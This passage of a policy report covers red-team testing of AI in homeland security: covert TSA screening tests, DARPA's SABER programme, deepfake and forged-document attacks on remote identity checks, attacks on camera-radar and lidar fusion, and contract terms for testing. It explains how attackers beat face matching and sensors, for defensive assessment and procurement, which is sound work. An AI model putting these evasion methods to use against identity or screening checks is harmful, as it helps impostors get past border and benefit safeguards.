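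DHS and TSA call the audit report misleading, say they have taken all the recommended steps, and cite more than 1,000 red-team tests as evidence that the change did not make airports less safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Without the methods and results, the number of tests doesn't show whether they are right, since 1,000 easy tests could miss a weakness that ten hard ones would find. The policy was still in place in April, when Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that TSA withdraw it, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*.

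A test of an attack on AI could easily meet the same obstacle, because a working method for fooling a scanner would also be highly classified. Before a covert test begins, the agency should decide who will receive the results. The recipients must include someone with the authority to change the process and, if the model is at fault, someone at the manufacturer with the right clearance.

### Building an attack on AI into a covert test

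To measure the last factor in the formula, testers running a covert test need to record what the model did on each attempt, as well as whether the item got through. Suppose they take 100 disguised items through a baggage line. The model misses 30, and officers find 6 of those anyway, perhaps in random searches. The model raises an alarm for the other 70, but officers search the bags badly and miss 7. In total, 31 items get through, but only 24 of them because of a model error. The estimate for the last factor is therefore 24 out of 30, or 80 percent.

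TSA's old records could not have supported this calculation. After each failure, Security Operations' testers had to choose one of three root causes: the officer lacked knowledge, lacked skill or did not give the task enough importance. If a disguise had defeated the detection model and the bag had raised no alarm, none of these would have fit. TSA has since replaced them with a longer list of causes linked to the procedure under test.

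Wrongly blaming staff has legal consequences too. A screener who fails a covert test is barred from performing that function until they complete remedial training. If the screener followed procedure and the model gave no alarm, the training does nothing about the attack. Requiring it may also make staff less willing to explain what happened, and the debriefing after a test is one of the few chances to find out why a screener trusted the display.

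When model errors are rare, testing the complete attack is a slow way to learn how well officers catch them. If a disguise fools the face-matching camera in 2 percent of attempts, 100 attempts will give the officer only about two false matches to catch. Testers can speed this up in a scenario test by making the display show a match for every impostor. But a person who can fool the camera probably looks something like the person they claim to be, so if testers pair people with identities at random, officers will catch many of the impostors and seem more reliable than they are. It would be better to use only faces and disguises that have already fooled the model in a component test.

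As in a component test, the team also has to send the same items through undisguised, on similar shifts and in similar bags, to measure how much the disguise reduced detection.

### How many attempts are enough

If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the highest success rate that is still plausible at the 95 percent confidence level is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 attempts, this gives the limit of almost 5 percent mentioned earlier. At that rate, a smuggling organisation that made 100 attempts would expect about five successes, so 60 failed attempts in a test do not prove that a process is safe.

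| Result | Observed success rate | Plausible range at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 attempts succeed | 0% | 0% to 5% |
| 20 of 100 succeed | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 24 of 30 model errors go unnoticed | 80% | 61% to 92% |
| 67 of 70 succeed (the reported 2015 figure) | 96% | 88% to 99% |

The last row shows that a small test can be enough when the result is extreme, as it was at those checkpoints, which clearly had a serious problem. Smaller differences take far more attempts to detect. To distinguish reliably between a 20 percent success rate without a disguise and 30 percent with one, testers would need about 290 attempts of each kind, while one of Inspection's scenarios in 2016 involved 280 tests in all. It therefore usually makes sense to measure the effect of a disguise in the laboratory and reserve the covert attempts for measuring what the officers do.

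All these ranges assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Attempts on the same shift rarely meet this condition, because they share officers, a supervisor, a queue and perhaps a badly adjusted scanner. If an officer finds the first item, the whole checkpoint may be alert for the rest of the day.

Suppose the 20 successes in 100 attempts came from ten shifts with ten attempts each. In the extreme case, every attempt succeeded on two shifts and none succeeded on the other eight. The testers would then have, in effect, ten observations instead of 100, and the plausible range for the average success rate would be roughly 3 to 56 percent.

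Most cases fall somewhere in between. Statisticians describe the similarity of results within a group by a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if the attempts are unrelated and 1 if all the attempts in a group end the same way. With *m* attempts in each group, *n* attempts are worth only about this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

With ten attempts per shift and a correlation of 0.3 within a shift, 100 attempts provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. This widens the range around 20 percent from 13–29 percent to roughly 9–38 percent. Making one attempt on each of 100 shifts would avoid most of the problem, but travel would cost much more. The 2015 tests may have the same problem, since 70 attempts at eight airports is about nine per airport. Roth said the results were consistent across every airport, which suggests that differences between airports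 did not distort the overall figure much.

Sixty failed attempts with the same disguise are good evidence about that disguise, but it is only one example of what an attacker might try. If the model handles that material or shape well, all 60 attempts will fail for the same reason. A team that can make 60 attempts might do better to try 12 disguises five times each. It would learn less about each disguise but would be more likely to find one that works.

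These calculations also depend on choosing shifts and airports at random. If managers choose quiet shifts to avoid delays, even a thousand attempts will give a precise estimate only for quiet shifts.

### SABER, a military red team for AI

The US military has recognised that it lacks process tests of this kind for AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, states in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that researchers have usually tested attacks under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, so it regards the danger to systems already in the field as "largely unknown". The SABER programme aims to build an exemplary AI red team with the techniques, tools and skills to assess such systems in operation.

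Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer whose 2022 briefing the first section cited, manages the programme. According to DARPA, he said that researchers know various ways to attack AI but have not fully explored how an adversary could combine them to cause real harm on the battlefield. In RAND's study of the Jeep and the drone, for example, the printed patch failed at a distance, but an adversary might have paired it with an intrusion into the drone's software or an attack on a second sensor.

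The test systems in DARPA's SABER programme include an off-road vehicle with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). DARPA plans to give the team different amounts of information about the systems to measure how much an attacker's knowledge matters. It also plans to form a single team from the organisations it selects, so a group that knows only conventional cyberattacks can work with one that makes physical objects to fool sensors.

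DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) set a deadline of May 20, 2025 for proposals. No results from the programme's operational exercises are public yet, so it is too early to judge whether its methods work. Homeland security agencies could probably borrow its tools for combining attacks and its comparison of access levels, especially for border towers and drones. These would help less at a checkpoint or an inspection booth, where the attack also has to get past an officer standing a metre from the attacker.

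## Choosing fixes, with a worked example

Once the agency knows from testing how an attack succeeds, it has to decide what to change. Fixes that target delivery, model error or missed detection each reduce one factor in the susceptibility formula. Fixes that limit the consequences reduce the loss from each failure but don't change susceptibility.

| What the fix reduces | Examples | What can undermine it |
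|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Trusted cameras and phones, control over who can change data and settings | Another way in, such as a website that accepts uploads |
| Model error | Retraining on known attacks, a stricter threshold, a second sensor | A new attack |
| Missed detection | A reviewer who judges independently, random secondary checks | Reviewers who are rushed or who follow the model |
| Consequence | A safe fallback, cancelling wrongful approvals, restoring an earlier model | Nobody notices the failure in time |

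### Five versions of a remote identity check

In a remote identity check, an applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, usually on their own phone. Software checks that the document looks genuine, that the selfie shows a live person and that the two faces match. In this example, a reviewer then looks at every application the software accepts. The attacker wants approval in someone else's name and submits a fake video of that person's face. All the numbers in the example are invented.

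The fake reaches the model in half of attempts, and the app blocks the rest. The model accepts 40 percent of the fakes that reach it, and the reviewer misses 30 percent of those. Susceptibility is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6 percent per attempt. But remote attackers can try repeatedly and cheaply in private, as *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) points out. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*, where *s* is the susceptibility. For ten tries, the chance is about 46 percent.

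| Version | Calculation | Success per try | Success over all tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 6% | 46% over ten |
| Model error halved | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 3% | 26% over ten |
| Delivery cut to 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 1.2% | 11% over ten |
| Reviewer cannot see the model's score and misses 0.12 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.12 | 2.4% | 22% over ten |
| Unfixed, with a limit of three tries | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 6% | 17% over three |

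Cutting delivery works best because it is the largest proportional cut. The factors multiply, so halving any one of them has the same effect. The agency should therefore look for the factor it can cut by the largest proportion at a reasonable cost, even if that factor is already the smallest.

The limit on tries does better than halving the model's errors and may be much cheaper. But it works only if the agency can tell which tries come from the same attacker. Someone with ten stolen identities could make three tries with each, 30 in all, and would have about an 84 percent chance of succeeding at least once. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, part of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for online services, recommends checks that can link such tries, including recognising a device that has applied before and watching for bursts of applications.

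The table also assumes that a fix leaves the other factors unchanged. Suppose the app's new checks block only crude fakes, and the tenth of attempts that still get through come from skilled attackers. Their fakes get past the model 80 percent of the time and past the reviewer 60 percent of the time. Susceptibility would then be 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048, hardly lower than before. These figures are consistent with the original averages, because the crude fakes would have been easier for both the model and the reviewer to catch. The agency therefore has to remeasure the later factors after it fixes an earlier one.

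### If the tries are not independent

An attacker who finds a way past the app's checks can probably use it again. In the extreme case, once one fake has reached the model, all later ones do too. Alternatively, the attacker might keep submitting the same fake and get the same result from the model every time. The table shows the chance of success in each case over ten tries, or over three with the limit.

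| Version | Attacker keeps a way past the app | Model always gives the fake the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Unfixed | 68% | 32% |
| Model error halved | 42% | 16% |
| Delivery cut to 0.1 | 34% | 11% |
| Independent reviewer | 36% | 18% |
| Limit of three tries | 23% | 15% |

If the attacker keeps a way past the app, the limit on tries becomes the best fix, because it leaves fewer tries to find that way and use it. Cutting delivery loses much of its advantage. If the model always gives the same result for the same fake, halving its errors becomes better than the independent reviewer, because repeating a fake that the model catches won't help the attacker. Real attacks probably fall between these cases, and attackers may also change the fake after each rejection. The testers can find out which case is closer by repeating some attacks and recording which step stopped each one.

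### If the attacker changes route

The attacker could also put their own photograph on a forged document in the victim's name, so that a genuine selfie would match it. Suppose the document check accepts 10 percent of forgeries and the reviewer misses 30 percent of those. This route then succeeds 3 percent of the time, so the fake video, at 6 percent, was the better choice before any fix. If the agency cuts the probability of delivering the fake video to 0.1, the attacker switches to the forged document and has a 26 percent chance of success over ten tries, compared with 11 percent for the fake video.

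A reviewer who misses only 12 percent of both kinds of fake would now be the better fix, because a fix that covers several routes can reduce the attacker's chance of success more than a stronger one that covers a single route. The video would succeed 2.4 percent of the time and the forged document 1.2 percent, so the attacker would stay with the video and have a 22 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

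Forged documents are a realistic alternative. In 2025, DHS tested commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, the successor to the demonstrations described earlier. Only two of seven document-checking products met DHS's security threshold, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One product rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10 percent of forgeries.

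Face matching was stronger. Ten of 16 products met all the thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. An attacker can improve the odds by choosing a victim who looks similar. For the median product, false matches were about 11 times as common between people with similar demographic characteristics as between random pairs, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. NIST allows one false match in 10,000. If that rate applied to random pairs and rose elevenfold, a similar-looking impostor would succeed only about 0.1 percent of the time, so a forged document would be much more likely to work.

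U.S. Customs and Border Protection's (CBP's) *Agency Information Collection Activities; Revision; Arrival and Departure Record (Form I-94)* (2025) describes a similar problem in ESTA, the online travel permit that visitors from visa-waiver countries need. The ESTA app takes a live selfie, compares it with the portrait on the passport's chip, and denies the application if the chip's digital certificate is invalid. The website accepts uploaded pictures and cannot read the chip. CBP found more than 2,400 poor-quality passport pages and more than 8,000 invalid passport photographs that led to negative or failed face comparisons. It believes some travellers upload bad pictures on purpose.

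These travellers only have to give the face-matching model a picture it can't use, not one that fools it, because the application can go ahead without a successful match. CBP's figures don't show how common the tactic is, because CBP gave no total to compare them with and many bad pictures are probably accidental. Still, improving the model would do nothing to stop the tactic.

CBP proposed closing the website to new applications and accepting them only through the app. *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal* (van der Velde, 2026) found that, as of December 3, 2026, CBP had not published the follow-up notice that normally comes next. CBP could instead hold every application whose comparison fails until an employee checks it. Applicants could then keep using the website, although it still could not read the chip.

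### The cost to honest applicants

Suppose 100,000 honest people and 100 impostors apply, and each impostor tries ten times, or as many times as the limit allows if that is fewer. The table compares the fixes using the results for independent tries and invented figures for how many honest applicants each fix would delay or turn away.

| Fix | Extra impostors stopped | Extra honest applicants affected | Honest applicants affected per extra impostor stopped |
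|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold that halves model error | 20 | 3,000 | About 150 |
| Trusted capture, which some phones can't provide | 35 | 3,000 | About 86 |
| Independent reviewer | 25 | 2,000 | About 81 |
| Limit of three tries | 29 | 200 | About 7 |

If there were one impostor instead of 100, each figure in the last column would be 100 times as large, and the stricter threshold would affect about 15,000 honest people for every impostor it stopped. The agency also needs to distinguish delays from refusals, because ten extra minutes may be acceptable, but losing a flight or a benefit payment is much worse.

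These drawbacks varied widely between products in the DHS rally, which tested 18 systems for detecting presentation attacks. Twelve were passive, examining the picture without asking the user to do anything, and six were active, for example asking the user to move. Only one passive system met the threshold for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. It missed 1.7 percent of attacks and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest users. One active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6 percent of honest users. Another missed 3.3 percent of attacks, rejected 4.8 percent of honest users and took 23 seconds on average.

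The best passive system therefore did better on both kinds of error than the active system that met every threshold. A stricter setting on the same product will usually inconvenience more honest people, but a better product may not. For 100,000 honest applicants, a false alarm rate of 4.8 percent means 4,800 extra reviews, which take 800 hours of staff time at ten minutes each. At 0.5 percent, the reviews take about 83 hours.

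Rates from a well-lit laboratory may also be too optimistic. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 volunteers. Vendors had set their systems to reject 1 percent of honest users, and the study counted how many systems kept this rate below 3 percent on all three phone models.

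| Conditions | Systems below 3 percent | Predicted rejections by a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Volunteer uses an automatic capture app alone | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

The phone could matter as much as the light. In low light, one system rejected 66 percent of honest volunteers on an iPhone but 4 percent on a Samsung phone. With a limit of three tries, about 29 percent of the iPhone users would fail all three if the tries were independent. The real share would probably be higher, because the room and the phone would stay the same. Howard and colleagues measured only honest users, so their results don't show which system is safest.

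People who reach a limit on attempts therefore need another route. NIST requires identity services to give applicants a way to resolve problems, and suggests offering a trained "trusted referee" to those who fail a fraud check. That route needs its own attack test, because impostors can also ask for help.

Small delays also add up. CBP expects about 14.5 million applications a year through the ESTA app, with the whole form taking 22 minutes each time, or 5.3 million hours in total. Each extra minute of identity checking would add about 241,000 hours a year.

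### How far to trust the capture device

NIST requires remote identity services to use technical checks that the sensor is genuine, such as looking for software that imitates a camera or phone. It also recommends authenticating the sensor or using device attestation, in which a device provides evidence that its hardware and software are authentic. These checks make it harder to insert fake video between the camera and the model, but they do much less to stop someone from wearing a mask or holding up a screen in front of a genuine phone.

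NIST sets numerical limits for errors in face matching, detecting presentation attacks and checking documents, but not for genuine-sensor checks. So an agency can't assume that buying such a check will cut delivery from 0.5 to 0.1. It has to measure the reduction by trying to deliver known fakes through a range of devices.

Control of data and settings needs separate measures. A trusted phone doesn't help if an employee can replace the photograph on file. The agency could require two people to approve such a change, and it could keep a record that neither of them can edit. NIST likewise requires controls against collusion by staff who take part in identity decisions.

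### When a second sensor helps

Adding another sensor is a common way to reduce model error. RAND's researchers recommended combining sensors, image resolutions and sampling rates to make attacks more expensive. But the benefit depends on how the system combines their results. Suppose an attack fools each of two checks 40 percent of the time, independently. If an applicant has to pass both, the attack succeeds 16 percent of the time. If passing either is enough, it succeeds 64 percent of the time, which is worse than using one check alone.

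Systems that add scores together can have a similar weakness. Suppose a face and fingerprint system accepts anyone whose two scores total at least 1.2, with each score running from 0 to 1. An impostor with an excellent fake face might score 0.95 for the face and 0.3 for their own fingerprint, and pass. Requiring at least 0.5 on each score would stop this impostor but might wrongly reject more people with worn fingerprints.

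Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* that faking one trait can defeat a system that combines several if its designers did not allow for this. They also found that earlier studies had exaggerated the danger by assuming that a fake scores as well as the real person. Actual fake faces and fingerprints usually scored lower, by an amount that depended on the material and technique. A system designed for the worst case may therefore reject honest people unnecessarily, so testers should use scores from actual fakes where they can.

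Driving research gives the clearest evidence that one compromised sensor can control the result. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar, altering recorded data from one sensor at a time. In one model that estimates distance, the weakest simulated motion blur in the camera images raised the average error from 2.0 to 7.2, and a medium blur raised it to 10.0. Attacks on the radar did much less damage. Removing 70 percent of the radar points lowered one object detector's accuracy score only from 0.575 to 0.559.

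The small effect of the radar attacks is only partly reassuring. Zhou and colleagues explain that the models rely mainly on the camera and use radar as supplementary evidence, so the radar could not make up for a bad picture. Their attacks were digital, and they did not try to fool both sensors at once.

An attack on a less important sensor can still do a lot of damage. In Cheng, Choi and colleagues' *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023), the models combined a camera with lidar, and lidar was more useful for locating objects. Attacks on the camera alone lowered the average detection score of a target object from 0.728 to 0.156 across the models tested.

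One remedy is to train the model to compare its inputs and discount one that disagrees with the others. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) reports that this improved resistance to an attack on one input without reducing accuracy on clean data. Zhou and colleagues propose consistency checks, estimates of each sensor's reliability and a fallback for when one fails, but did not test them. A similar check can work within a single picture. Route Fifty's *Thwarting adversarial AI with context awareness* reported that researchers in California trained software to detect objects that don't fit their surroundings, such as a speed-limit sign at a crossing, and improved on an earlier method by more than 20 percent. Attackers can respond by altering the surroundings too.

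Consistency checks fail when the attacker can make both inputs agree. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated false camera and lidar signals that matched each other and deceived a model 85.5 percent of the time across 400 scenes. They inserted the signals into the data, so this figure does not measure how often a physical attack would succeed. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) recommends either checking that sensor outputs have not been tampered with or using sensors that an attacker would have to compromise in different ways.

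Combining sensors also makes a system depend on their timing. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a test in which delaying the lidar by one frame cut a system's detection accuracy by 88.5 percent. An assessor of a border tower should therefore test each sensor alone, both sensors together, and the link between them. At an inspection booth, a fingerprint adds the most protection if the officer checks it against a record that the attacker could not have changed along with the photograph.

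### Measuring the human in the loop

Agencies often describe a person who reviews a model's output as a safeguard. In the example, the value of that safeguard depends entirely on the reviewer's miss rate, which an organisation chart doesn't show. If the reviewer misses 12 percent of the fakes that fool the model, susceptibility is 2.4 percent. If the reviewer approves everything the model accepts, susceptibility is 20 percent, and an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is about 89 percent.

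Hiding the model's score will not necessarily produce the lower rate. The Maryland Test Facility's experiments suggest that it may only make reviewers stricter, so that they reject more honest applicants as well as more impostors. The agency has to measure both how often reviewers reject honest applicants and how often they accept fakes that have already fooled the model.

Such a test doesn't need to be very large. If reviewers who saw the score missed 30 of 100 fakes and those who didn't see it missed 12 of another 100, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the miss rates would be about 22 to 40 percent and 7 to 20 percent. These intervals don't overlap, so the agency could be fairly confident that the change had helped, if it had assigned reviewers and fakes to the two groups at random. The agency should mix the fakes into ordinary work so that reviewers don't expect them.

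NIST requires services to assess the people who compare faces and to reassess them every year. Their training must reflect realistic attacks, such as applicants who resemble the person in the photograph. However, NIST sets no maximum error rate for these reviewers, so a service could assess them as required and still keep a review step that catches very few attacks. For video interviews, NIST also requires unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. An agency should measure how many more fakes its interviewers catch with these requests than without them.

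Random secondary checks add little protection against a single attempt. If staff thoroughly recheck 10 percent of approvals and miss 12 percent of the impostors among them, they will find only 8.8 percent of wrongful approvals. But if an organised group has obtained 20 approvals, the chance of finding at least one is about 84 percent. Staff can then expose the wider operation if they can trace the other approvals through a shared device or phone number.

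### Monitoring and response

Because a successful attack raises no alarm, the agency needs to plant fakes and do random rechecks to find out what the process misses. It can also spot changes by tracking failed photo comparisons, repeated tries from one device, the share of applicants using the fallback, and how often reviewers disagree with the model. A rise in failed comparisons might mean a faulty software update or a group of attackers, so someone has to examine the cases.

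NIST requires identity services to monitor how well their fraud checks work and recommends periodic independent tests, such as red-teaming. It also requires them to prevent rejected applicants from working out which of their details were correct, because an attacker could use that information to improve the next attempt.

Before the system goes into service, the agency should decide who can pause automatic approvals, who can restore an earlier model, and how staff will preserve suspicious inputs. RAND researchers recommended dedicated teams to detect, identify and respond to attacks on military AI. A homeland security agency might share one team between several systems, as long as somebody is on duty whenever the process runs. The response plan also needs a fallback that can handle the extra work. If pausing the model sends 5,000 applications a day to staff who can check 500, managers will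 be under pressure to turn the model back on before anyone has found the fault.

Recovery can be as valuable as prevention. If the agency finds and cancels half of all wrongful approvals before anyone uses them, the expected loss halves, just as it would if susceptibility fell from 6 to 3 percent. But the cancellation has to reach everyone who relies on the approval. CBP found hundreds of fraudulent ESTAs that facilitators had created to support visa applications. Travellers presented printouts of them and falsely claimed that the ESTA holder was their spouse. Cancelling the record in CBP's database would not help if the official who saw the printout never checked the database.

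### When to test again

A test result applies to the process as it was on the day of the test. The agency should decide in advance which changes will trigger a new test and which parts of the original test it will repeat.

| Trigger | What may have changed | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Model error | Repeat the earlier attacks and design new ones for this version |
| New threshold | Model error, false alarms, reviewers' workload | Measure both error rates, then retest reviewers if the number of alarms changes |
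| New sensor, including new phone models | Delivery, model error | Repeat the device checks and physical attacks in good and poor conditions |
| New supplier | Any factor | Review who controls data and updates, then test the component and its connections |
| New staffing pattern | Missed detection | Send planted fakes through the new shifts, team or contractor |
| New known attack | Any factor | Try the attack on the component and, if it works, on the full process |

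Some changes don't need a covert test. A small software update might need only an overnight run of stored attacks, followed by a process test if the model's error rate has risen above an agreed limit. A staffing change might not affect the model's results but could still need a test with reviewers, particularly if each reviewer now has half as long to look at an application.

The agency will learn of some changes only if a supplier reports them. NIST requires identity services to document how they tell their customers about changes to data sources, vendors and biometric algorithms. Other changes happen gradually, with no specific date, as applicants buy new phones and attackers get better tools. The agency should therefore also set a date for the next full test, perhaps a year away, and bring it forward if any of the triggers occurs.

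## Using the results to buy, approve or reject a system

An agency has the most influence over a vendor before it signs a contract, while it can still choose another product or ask for better terms. Afterwards, it may have to pay for each fix or keep using a system it knows is weak. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), also known as memorandum M-25-22, tells federal agencies what to do at each stage of buying AI. It accompanies M-25-21, the memorandum on using AI described earlier.

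| Stage | What M-25-22 says | What the assessment contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the need | Agencies must identify foreseeable uses and potential risks | The mission failure, the process map and the attacker |
| Soliciting bids | Agencies must tell vendors what documentation a high-impact use will require | A testable limit on successful attacks, and the access testers will need |
| Comparing bidders | Agencies must test products "to the greatest extent practicable" | Results from the same attacks on every product |
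| Acceptance | No separate acceptance test | A process test of the version the vendor delivers |
| Authorisation to operate | An agency official must authorise the system before deployment | Weaknesses in the surrounding software, and any that remain after fixes |
| Renewal | Agencies should periodically weigh value, risk and cost | Retest results and the vendor's record of fixing problems |
| Exit | Agencies should set criteria for ending use, where practicable | The attack success rate at which use will stop |

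### Which rules are in force

M-25-22 covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and older contracts that an agency renews or extends after that date. TSA awarded the contract for its current machines that compare passengers' faces with their identity documents in April 2023, according to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026). The memorandum would apply once TSA renews or extends that contract, and TSA could use the renewal to add testing rights. M-25-22 appears to remain in force. OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026), an entry in its policy database, described it in the present tense in May 2026, and public sources show no later withdrawal.

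The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, intelligence agencies or common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. DHS's Directive 139-08 covers some of what the memorandum leaves out. The January 2025 version set rules for how the department buys, tests and operates AI, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*, and CDO Magazine reported that it covered the department's intelligence elements. That version also barred staff from using AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement action, so a person had to take part in those decisions. This is another reason to test staff along with the product.

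The revised directive has been in force since September 2026, and Wilkinson found its scope and content mostly unchanged. The Chief AI Officer can waive its requirements, so a programme that wants a dependable right to test should put that right in the contract.

A third set of rules comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies use. Its new clause on large language models took effect on October 19, 2026 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model for safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and suspend the model's use at any time. This wording probably covers automated prompt-injection tests, but it less clearly allows the government to use human attackers or to test the model together with the staff who use it.

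GSA's proposed clause would not help much with a baggage scanner. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to AI of every kind, but the June draft covered only language models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA also addresses such rules to its own contracting offices in *RGO-2026-01* (2026). A DHS office that buys detection software directly from a manufacturer would probably have to negotiate similar rights itself.

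### What an agency must get and what it has to negotiate

Under M-25-22, contracts must let the agency evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter. Vendors must provide "the access and time necessary" for an independent evaluation. But the memorandum is addressed to agencies, and only the contract binds the vendor. If the contracting officer leaves these terms out, the agency may have no right to test the system.

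Agencies must use their own data in these evaluations, and the vendor should not be able to see it. This rule suits attack tests well because a pass means little if the vendor has already seen the attacks. The vendor still needs examples to fix a weakness, so testers can prepare two sets of attacks of the same kind, give the vendor one set after a failure, and keep the other for the retest.

The agency may instead let the vendor run the tests, as long as the agency monitors them closely and gets enough detail to verify or reproduce the results, if practicable. This may be adequate for measuring ordinary accuracy, but it is a poor way to look for attacks, because the vendor has little reason to search hard for one that could lose it the contract.

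Other protections depend on negotiation. OMB only encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards and that vendors restore the old version if a new one fails. It says agencies "should consider" requiring notice of new features. M-25-22 does not require adversarial testing, set deadlines for fixes or make vendors pay for retests. It forbids contracts that stop an agency from sharing a vendor's test results internally, so CBP could presumably pass them to TSA. Sharing them with another department might require another contract term.

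### Writing a requirement that a product can fail

"The system shall be robust to adversarial attack" is a weak requirement. Every product resists some attacks and succumbs to others, so the vendor and the agency could disagree about whether the system meets it. Such disputes can delay a program. HART, the biometric database that DHS is building to replace its old one, is more than seven years late, and GAO lists disagreements over the meaning of requirements among the causes.

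For the remote identity check in the previous section, a testable version might read:

> Together, the software and the agency's reviewers must let through no more than 2 percent of attempts by an attacker who has the public app and photographs of the victim but no knowledge of the software's internals. Testing must demonstrate this at 95 percent confidence. At the same settings, the process must reject no more than 1 percent of genuine applicants.

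This wording specifies the attacker, the process, the failure rate and the confidence level, and it limits both kinds of error at the same settings. The solicitation should also state who will design the attacks and how long they may spend on them.

Because the vendor does not control the agency's reviewers, the agency can keep the 2 percent limit as its own condition for using the system and give the vendor a separate limit for the software. If reviewers miss 30 percent of the fakes that fool the software, the software may accept at most about 6.7 percent of fakes, since 0.067 × 0.3 is about 0.02. The vendor is then responsible for keeping the software within the 6.7 percent limit, and the agency is responsible for its reviewers' 30 percent miss rate.

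The pass mark also has to give good products a reasonable chance of passing. A process could show an attack success rate of 2 percent or less at 95 percent confidence if none of 149 independent attempts succeeded. But a process with a true rate of 1 percent, half the limit, would pass only about 22 percent of the time. Giving it an 80 percent chance of passing would take nearly 1,000 attempts. An agency that can't run that many should openly accept a higher limit or a lower confidence level, because otherwise it may reject good products by chance.

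### Comparing bidders

Testing every product against the full process would be slow, so the agency could run the same stored attacks on all the products, then let testers design new attacks for two or three finalists. Testers need to spend the same time on each finalist, because a product attacked for a day will tend to look safer than one attacked for a week. Vought suggests that agencies consider building a test environment on their own networks, which could also reveal weaknesses in how a product connects to existing systems.

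The agency's own reviewers should then try the finalists, because people can respond differently to different products. In a military programme on autonomous air combat, expert test pilots often overrode the software too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. The face-matching volunteers described earlier instead shifted their judgement towards the label they saw. A product with a slightly worse model but a clearer display could therefore let fewer impostors through.

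### Turning findings into contract terms

The time limits below are illustrations. A vendor may need longer, and a system that guards against more serious harm may need shorter ones.

| Subject | Wording an agency could ask for | Support in M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testers | The production version, with its numerical scores, for the agency's staff and its outside testers | Access required; the kind of access is negotiable |
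| Model changes | 30 days' notice, early access to the new version, and the old version kept available until the agency finishes its retest | Encouraged in part |
| Data provenance | A list of training data sources, and of the organisations that can alter or label the data | Encourages documentation in general |
| Logs | Input, score, threshold and model version for every case, including those the system cleared | Monitoring required; contents of logs not specified |
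| Fixes | An interim safeguard within 5 days and a permanent fix within 60 | Encourages correction, with no deadline |
| Retests | The vendor pays after a failed test or a change it chose to make | None |

Separate deadlines for an interim safeguard and a permanent fix are useful because retraining a model takes time and can create new weaknesses. In the first five days, the vendor could restore an earlier version or help the agency send more cases to reviewers. The agency and vendor should agree in advance on the cost of the extra reviews and who will pay.

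Notice of a change protects the agency only if it arrives early enough to allow a test. GSA's clause requires contractors to report a material change that weakens a language model's safeguards or performance within seven calendar days. If the seven days run from the change, staff could use the weaker model for a week before being told. In a blog post, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) notes that the clause combines notice with access to the successor model and testing by the buyer, and recommends the same structure to private companies.

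Suppliers further down the chain are harder to bind by contract. Under the GSA clause, the main contractor must make its "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, but the clause's obligations pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. A company that labels training images for the model's developer could poison the model without ever handling such data. An agency buying a baggage scanner would need to require the manufacturer to disclose these companies and accept responsibility for their work.

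### Who accepts the remaining risk

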